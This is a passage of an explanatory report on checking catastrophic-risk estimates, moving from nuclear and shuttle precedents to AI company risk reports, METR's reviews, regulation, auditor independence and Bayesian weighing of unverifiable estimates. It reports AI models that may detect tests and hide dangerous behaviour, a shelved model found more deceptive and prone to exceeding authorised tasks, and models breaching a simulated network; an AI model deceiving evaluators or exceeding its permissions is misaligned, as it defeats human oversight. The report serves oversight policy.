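Benjamin and colleagues compared the prediction with three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, over about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The observed rate is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The table adds 95% confidence intervals and other ways of counting.

| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval |
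|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 550 |
| Only Fukushima | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 590,000 to 1 in 2,700 |
| Each of Fukushima's three melted cores separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |

The first interval barely includes WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000. If that figure were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%, which casts doubt on the figure but does not refute it. Decades of operation at hundreds of reactors have therefore not quite settled whether the estimate was four times too low.

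Benjamin and colleagues use the second row to argue that the risk in the early years was up to ten times the prediction. This probably exaggerates the gap, because a count that stops just after an accident tends to show a high rate. The interval in the last row is too narrow because it treats three meltdowns from one tsunami as independent. But counting all five meltdowns is still right for estimating how many reactors will melt, rather than how many accidents there will be.

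It is harder to decide which accidents to count. Benjamin and colleagues think that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts had covered. They think Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because of poor control-room instruments, which WASH-1400 had left out, and Chernobyl because of operators' actions that no risk analysis of the time included. Counting Fukushima alone gives 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. The NRC's history, however, credits WASH-1400 with foreseeing the sort of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Counting both accidents would give 1 in 7,500.

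Leaving out accidents that the analysts missed is a fair way to check their arithmetic, but a town deciding whether to accept a reactor needs the total risk, because a meltdown from an unlisted cause would be just as dangerous to its residents. There is also a good argument for leaving out Chernobyl, because WASH-1400 covered American reactors and the Soviet design was very different.

### Failure paths that the analysts left out

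The gap between known and total risk was similar for the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a full analysis at the time would have found. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three. Most of the missing risk came from the two failures that destroyed Challenger and Columbia.

New machines tend to have more of these hidden risks. The total risk was about ten times the known risk for early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk models usually describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early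 faults.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk for what the analysts have missed. The margin is about four times the calculated risk for a new technology that an organisation develops in a hurry, with cost or schedule mattering at least as much as safety. Under extreme time pressure, it is up to nine times. A calculated risk of 0.1% would become about 0.5% in the first case and up to 1% in the second. They acknowledge that most of their data comes from spaceflight.

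Some omissions come from assumptions that nobody has checked against experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, complained that reactor risk studies assumed plants always obeyed safety rules, although more than a thousand violations were found each year. The studies also assumed that plants had no design faults and suffered no damage from ageing. These assumptions all lower the estimate, but cautious assumptions elsewhere may raise it, which helps explain why Lewis's group could not say whether WASH-1400 overestimated or underestimated the risk.

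Organisations can also avoid looking at a risk they have reason to suspect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A fixed margin is unlikely to solve this, because people who don't want to find a danger can also choose a small one.

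### Rankings can be better than totals

After Challenger, NASA's list of critical parts grew from 2,369 to 4,686. The list gave no probabilities, so managers could not use it to decide which parts to improve first. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that trial risk analyses then found most of the danger in a small number of parts. A study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles found that 15% of them accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to start. The ranking of the tiles would be the same even if every probability in such a study were five times too low.

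The interagency panel put the risk of booster failure at 1 in 1,000 and judged it the most likely cause of a disaster. Its estimate was probably far too low, but it was right to rank booster failure first. Under NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, the boosters would have been well down any list of urgent repairs.

Rankings mislead when analysts leave out a possible failure or badly underrate it. In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that foam insulation falling from the fuel tank could damage the tiles, and that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Two years later, foam from the tank broke the front edge of Columbia's wing, where the shuttle had carbon panels instead of tiles. Analysts had noticed the falling foam but underestimated the damage it could do.

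Tests might similarly show a regulator that one AI model is more dangerous than another, but not how dangerous either is. The comparison holds only if the tests miss about as much in both models, and they may miss more in a model that can detect testing and hide dangerous behavior.

### Why AI is harder to assess

Shuttles and reactors consist of parts with known functions. Engineers can run a pump until it breaks, and they know what happens to the cooling when it does. A large AI model has no comparable components with measured failure rates, and it may cause harm while working as its developers built it to. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that fault trees and event trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, because these risks also involve interacting economic and political events.

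Spaceflight and nuclear power also had many trials. Ullian could count nearly 2,900 rockets, and Benjamin and colleagues would drop their margin only after at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and only if its risk had levelled off. AI models run billions of times, which gives plenty of evidence about ordinary mistakes. But companies replace them within months, and harmless use of one model is weak evidence of what a more capable one could do. A margin of four or nine times the known risk also helps little if nobody has measured that risk.

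Finally, people survived the failures and learned from them. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell almost tenfold over the programme, mainly in steps after disasters, with little improvement over the first 25 flights. Developers could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but human extinction would leave nobody to correct the estimate.

AI developers can still learn from near misses, such as a model getting around a safeguard without doing any damage. NASA had seen seals leak on 14 flights and had a good idea of what a worse leak would do. With AI, experts disagree about which incidents are early signs of a catastrophe, so they could reach very different estimates from the same number of incidents.

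## Company risk reports and the outside checks on them

Before the Challenger accident, the panel that reviewed NASA's booster estimate could compare it with the record of earlier rockets. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so anyone who checks an AI company's estimate depends on evidence from the company. Some companies now publish risk reports that make a case for how dangerous their own systems are. Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good one to examine in full because METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed two parts of it and saw evidence that the public did not.

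### Anthropic's report of August 2026

The report runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July, including the unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for such reports' contents, redactions and outside review. Anthropic writes this policy and can change it. After publishing its first report under the policy in February, the company revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological or chemical weapons.

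Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers, and none is worse than "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, two of the four ratings had worsened since February. The risk from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon worsened because Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and readers of that report could not have found it.

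The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into eight claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Four arguments support this claim, and Anthropic grades each. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" given either experience with earlier models or the results of alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" given either experiments with deliberately adversarial training or how the company trained these particular models.

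The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the arguments for it. That can be sound if the arguments are independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and an "unlikely" argument alone would bring her down to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. Two of each, if independent, would together bring her down to about 1.8%. But if all four rely on the same assumption, such as that the models behave no better when they notice a test, together they are little stronger than the best one, and she should stay near 20%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

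The next step is just as open to interpretation. If the models were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would mitigate the harm. If "very unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is 4%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%, a twentieth as much.

Anthropic's 2024 policy left the final judgement to two insiders, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to tell the board. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a larger role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns no shares in the company but appoints some of its directors. The Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should do so next time. METR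 still reviewed parts of that report by arrangement with the company. Anthropic also published a review by its own model, Claude, which may well be good at spotting weak arguments but is not an independent judge of whether it can be trusted.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR had been hard on the February report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". (Small samples are weak evidence even when everyone agrees. If 15 employees all say that a model can't do their job, up to 18% of the whole staff might still think it can.)

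METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A lack of public reports is useful evidence only when the public can use the model, so it would not help with Model 2.

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research in much more depth than its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The METR staff who examined the section on automated research also saw a good deal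 of other private data.

That section concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe. The public version called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The company's central estimate was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

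METR was right about that. Suppose the true factor is as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, and that reasonable values run from 1.3 to 3. (METR later gave this range for how much faster the company's models were improving, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.) The chance that the factor is above 2 is then about 47%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the chance somewhat, but a reader of the public version would have concluded that the factor was not above 2.

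METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, wrote in November that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. The review therefore cast doubt on whether the threshold had worked as intended, by giving a warning before any change in the risk rating.

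The public can see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review, after METR had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

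He may well be right, but because of the redactions, a legislator now has to trust METR much as she once had to trust Anthropic. METR has less at stake. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it could hardly do this work if they stopped.

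In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR better terms for future work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish and may request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

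Anthropic likened the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators keep permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He said banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That is a good reason to send more people and to ask METR which parts of the company it didn't have time to examine.

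### OpenAI's shelved model and its "Critical" rating

In September, OpenAI dropped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders could not judge from its announcement whether the standards were strict enough. The company released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

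Outsiders could check OpenAI's claim about its models' cyberattack abilities much more directly. The company had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level on its own scale for dangerous abilities. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

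The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating. An evaluator can confirm that a model is able to do something dangerous by watching it do it, but no similar demonstration could confirm that severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Governments should therefore expect outside tests to help far more with checking a company's claims about dangerous abilities than its claims that misalignment is unlikely.

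Such tests also depend on the company's consent, and Anthropic had reportedly declined to give the same institute its latest model before release. A joint exercise makes it harder for one company to choose easier terms than its rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the report. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

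### What governments receive

Most estimates that reach governments still come from the developers. The table shows the main legal routes as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who estimates | Who receives it | What the public sees | What happens with internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessment at release | The state gets periodic summaries, which stay confidential |
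| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer's safety framework and the office's annual reports | The public does not see the assessments |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with outside evaluators in some cases | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, where the Code calls for one | A model kept purely for internal use may fall outside the law |
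| US federal pre-release access | The developer and government testers | The federal government | Almost nothing | Access is tied to release, so an unreleased model can escape |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulation Gains Momentum With California's New Law*. Before releasing a model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe any outside evaluations. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers* adds that they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The Governor of California (2025) highlighted the law's whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

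But the law gives little detail on how to assess the risk, as Jackson and colleagues point out. It also doesn't require an independent check of the result, because legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes.

SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish, so its contents matter. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that it contained no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Automated research would involve internal use, so the omission concerns the risk on which METR and Anthropic disagreed.

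New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments then brought it close to California's SB 53. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows in ordinary cases.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess "systemic" risks, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a full report on each model. The Code also asks for independent outside evaluation, though a company can skip this if it shows that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign and has to show in another way that it complies with the law.

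The federal government's check relies least on the developers' own estimates and is also the hardest for outsiders to examine. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials can access leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it isn't one. The Information reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials find that a model is dangerous, state regulators and members of Congress may never see the evidence.

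Model 2 shows how much the public's knowledge of a model's risks depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so neither SB 53 nor the federal framework required the company to publish an assessment of it. The public knows about its risks because Anthropic chose to include it in the August report.

Most large companies disclose little about such dangers unless they have to. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The study left out several leading developers because they were not listed. Companies may know about a risk without discussing it in public, but mandatory disclosure can also change what they do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which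 found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report. However, officials can measure emissions and compare them with the previous year's, whereas a company could much more easily meet a legal requirement to estimate catastrophe risk without saying anything informative.

### California's laws on independent assessment

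On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's post, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may check an AI system. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls one of them, SB 813, the first law of its kind in the United States (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to draw up criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

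No developer has to hire a verifier. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care if the model injured someone, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption removed the danger that a lenient certificate would protect a careless company in court, but it also removed most of the incentive to seek one. Several AI safety groups supported a later version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

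The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

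### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Whether such rules are enough depends on how much a checker's report changes when the company picks and pays the checker. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there already required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

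The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, with a fixed fee that covered the cost of a proper audit. Independent engineers revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

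Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (the dust and soot in their smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from replacing dishonest people.

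The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the source of the money, and AI regulators would find them hardest to copy. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again a few weeks later. A second evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a network, or count the incidents in a company's logs again, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. The Gujarat rules would therefore improve the evidence in a risk report more than its conclusion.

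### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies are a closer match in this respect, because they judge the probability of a rare event. They once charged investors for bond ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest.

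Competition between agencies did not fix this. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can threaten to leave a strict one.

The best-known rating failure is weaker evidence that payment by issuers biases ratings. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuers had paid for those ratings, but the agencies had also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Unbiased agencies using the same models would have made many of the same mistakes, so changing who pays can remove a bias without giving the raters the knowledge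 they lack.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American legislatures are considering or trying the arrangement that went wrong with credit ratings, in which companies hire their own assessors. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. According to PRIA, Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia has asked a commission to report on the idea by November 2026.

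Supporters such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield want the government to set the safety outcomes and let private organisations compete over how to check them. Specialists who test models every week can update their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a private firm can pay higher salaries than a regulator can. METR's work supports this approach, since METR found a problem in Anthropic's public wording that few civil servants would have had the access or expertise to find.

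LawAI says most of these schemes would let the developer choose its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to avoid unfavorable reports. California's ban on payment by results doesn't remove that reason. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks an honest but unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing it the next five years' work. That report would then cost the verifier an expected $5 million, even though no single fee depended on its findings. Because there are only a handful of large developers, losing one as a client could ruin a small firm.

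A state could copy Gujarat by collecting the fees in a common fund and assigning the verifiers itself. It would need several qualified verifiers to choose from, and METR is so far the only organisation on Anthropic's top tier. This still looks like the easiest improvement to the current laws, because it changes who hires the verifiers but can rely on the same outside experts.

### Mandatory insurance

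LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. An insurer also has to quote a price, and a legislator could learn more from a sharp rise in that price after a new model than from a change in a risk rating from "very low" to "low".

Insurance works best for harms that the insurer can afford to cover. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $50 million. The insurer therefore has little reason to care whether the worst case would cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, and it has no financial reason to account for extinction, since it would not be around to pay. Anthropic has told investors that even the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic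 incident.

A premium could still be a useful estimate of the risk of smaller disasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought far more likely. A government that adopted compulsory insurance would need another way to estimate losses above the policy limit.

### Government testing

A government institute does not need a developer's fee and, unlike any private firm, can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. It can also report to ministers in confidence, which removes much of the reason for redactions like those in METR's November report. The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models are probably the best example so far of an outside body confirming an alarming estimate.

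But governments have interests too. Britain's agriculture ministry had to protect farmers' incomes while it reassured the public about BSE, and the Trump administration is worried about losing the AI race with China. An institute that answers to such an administration may come under pressure to find that American models are safe, or that a model from a company the president dislikes is dangerous. If the institute publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its findings were influenced in this way. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving the institute a legal right of access, so that it didn't need the consent of the company or the president, and by requiring it to publish at least its methods and verdicts.

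### Companies inspecting each other

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect every plant. The teams include engineers from rival operators, who know where to look for problems and are hard to fool. Their reports go to the plants' chief executives, and an industry insurer uses the institute's ratings to set premiums. The operators have a strong motive to be strict with one another, because federal law requires all of them to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, if damages from an accident at one plant exceed its insurance. American plants later had far fewer emergency shutdowns, although government regulation also became tighter in those years.

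AI companies already have some practice at checking each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published what they found. Engineers at a rival company may be the only outsiders who can read a training log as quickly as the people who wrote it. Rivals also have a reason to check each other, because a disaster at one company would probably lead to strict laws for all of them.

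Most nuclear operators, however, sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share a better way to run a pump without helping a competitor. An AI company that let a competitor's engineers study Model 2 would reveal the roadmap that McCandlish wanted to keep secret. Companies that share an interest in avoiding regulation might also agree to judge each other leniently. The nuclear institute keeps its ratings confidential so that operators will be frank with it. This helps them fix their faults but leaves people who live near a plant no better informed about the risk.

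## How to decide on an estimate one cannot verify

Outside checks on AI companies will probably stay incomplete, so decision-makers will have to act on some estimates they can't verify. They can still learn from an estimate by comparing how likely the estimator would be to give it if the risk were high and if it were low.

### Treating a report as evidence

Suppose a regulator thinks the risk of a catastrophe from a new AI model is either 0.1% or 5%, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is halfway between them, at 2.55%. The company then reports that the risk is low. She believes that a company would say this 95% of the time if the risk were 0.1%, and 80% of the time if it were 5%. Bayes' rule tells her how to update:

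odds that the risk is low = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the risk is low ÷ chance of the report if it is high)

The odds that the model is safe rise from 1:1 to about 1.19:1, a probability of 54%. Her estimate of the risk is now 0.54 × 0.1% + 0.46 × 5%, or about 2.3%, so the reassurance has hardly changed it. A "low" rating from an independent evaluator who gives that rating to 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would move the odds to 4.5:1 and her estimate to about 1%.

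| Her estimate after one report | From the company | From the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| "High" | 4.0% | 4.5% |

A company's warning is almost as informative to the decision-maker as the evaluator's, because a company with a dangerous model is four times as likely to give a warning as a company with a safe model.

A report is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. If the regulator refuses any model with a risk above 2%, she would refuse this one without a report, and only the evaluator, not the company, could change her mind. If her limit is 3%, she would approve the model without a report, and the company's report could change her decision only if it is bad news.

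The 95% and 80% are made up, but a regulator could base such rates on evidence. In the Gujarat trial, the factories' own auditors reported 7% of factories for breaking the particulate limit, when 59% had broken it. If the auditors never accused a factory falsely, they passed about 88% of the offenders. The trial's new rules would cut that rate to roughly 18%. Both rates are close to those in the example.

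A regulator could also plant faults, as Murray and colleagues did with their expert reviewer. It could give evaluators 20 models, each with a hidden dangerous ability, and count how many they catch. If they miss four, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. After a report of "low", the regulator's estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.7%. Planted faults are also probably easier to find than a model's own attempts to hide something.

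Some of a company's past ratings can also help show how reliable its estimates are. Anthropic discovered that its filters had had a gap for eleven months, which showed that an earlier rating had been too favourable. Such discoveries give only a minimum error rate, because other mistakes may go undiscovered.

Multiplying the evidence from two reports is correct only if the reports are independent. If the company and the evaluator both say "low", the regulator's estimate should fall to about 0.9%. But if the evaluator worked only from the company's documents, any error in those documents could mislead both, and the second report deserves less weight.

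### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Some reports contain a number and an argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is really the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Her estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

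A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, although they know that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

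Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

For an AI company's safety case, the theory might be that a misaligned model would behave badly in tests, and the model might be that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a regulator gives the theory a 90% chance of being right, the model 80% and the calculations 98%. The whole argument then has about a 71% chance of being sound. If the company calculated a risk of 0.1%, and the regulator would put the risk at 3% without the argument, her estimate should be

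0.71 × 0.1% + 0.29 × 3% ≈ 0.95%

More than nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so the estimate would change little if the company refined its calculation and got 0.01%. A second, independent argument of the same quality would help far more. The chance that both are wrong would be only about 9%, and the estimate would fall to 0.35%.

A regulator who can't estimate how likely the argument is to be sound can work backwards from the largest risk she would accept. If that is 0.5%, the argument has to be at least 86% likely to be sound. She may find it easier to judge whether she is that confident than to choose a probability herself.

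Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new collider, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It was flawed, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the danger is real.

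One physicist gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by CERN's Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Advanced AI is different because people have described mechanisms by which it could cause a catastrophe.

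Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises very low risk estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, but it can lower high ones. If a senator thinks an argument that the risk is 10% has an even chance of being wrong, and she would otherwise put the risk at 1%, her estimate should be 5.5%. Decision-makers who allow for mistakes in a company's safety case should also allow for them in a warning.

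Decision-makers should also avoid counting the same error twice. An evaluator may call a dangerous model safe because of a faulty argument, so the evaluator's 20% error rate already includes such mistakes. Decision-makers can use error rates for a verdict such as "low" and the formula for a calculated number.

### When to let an expert decide

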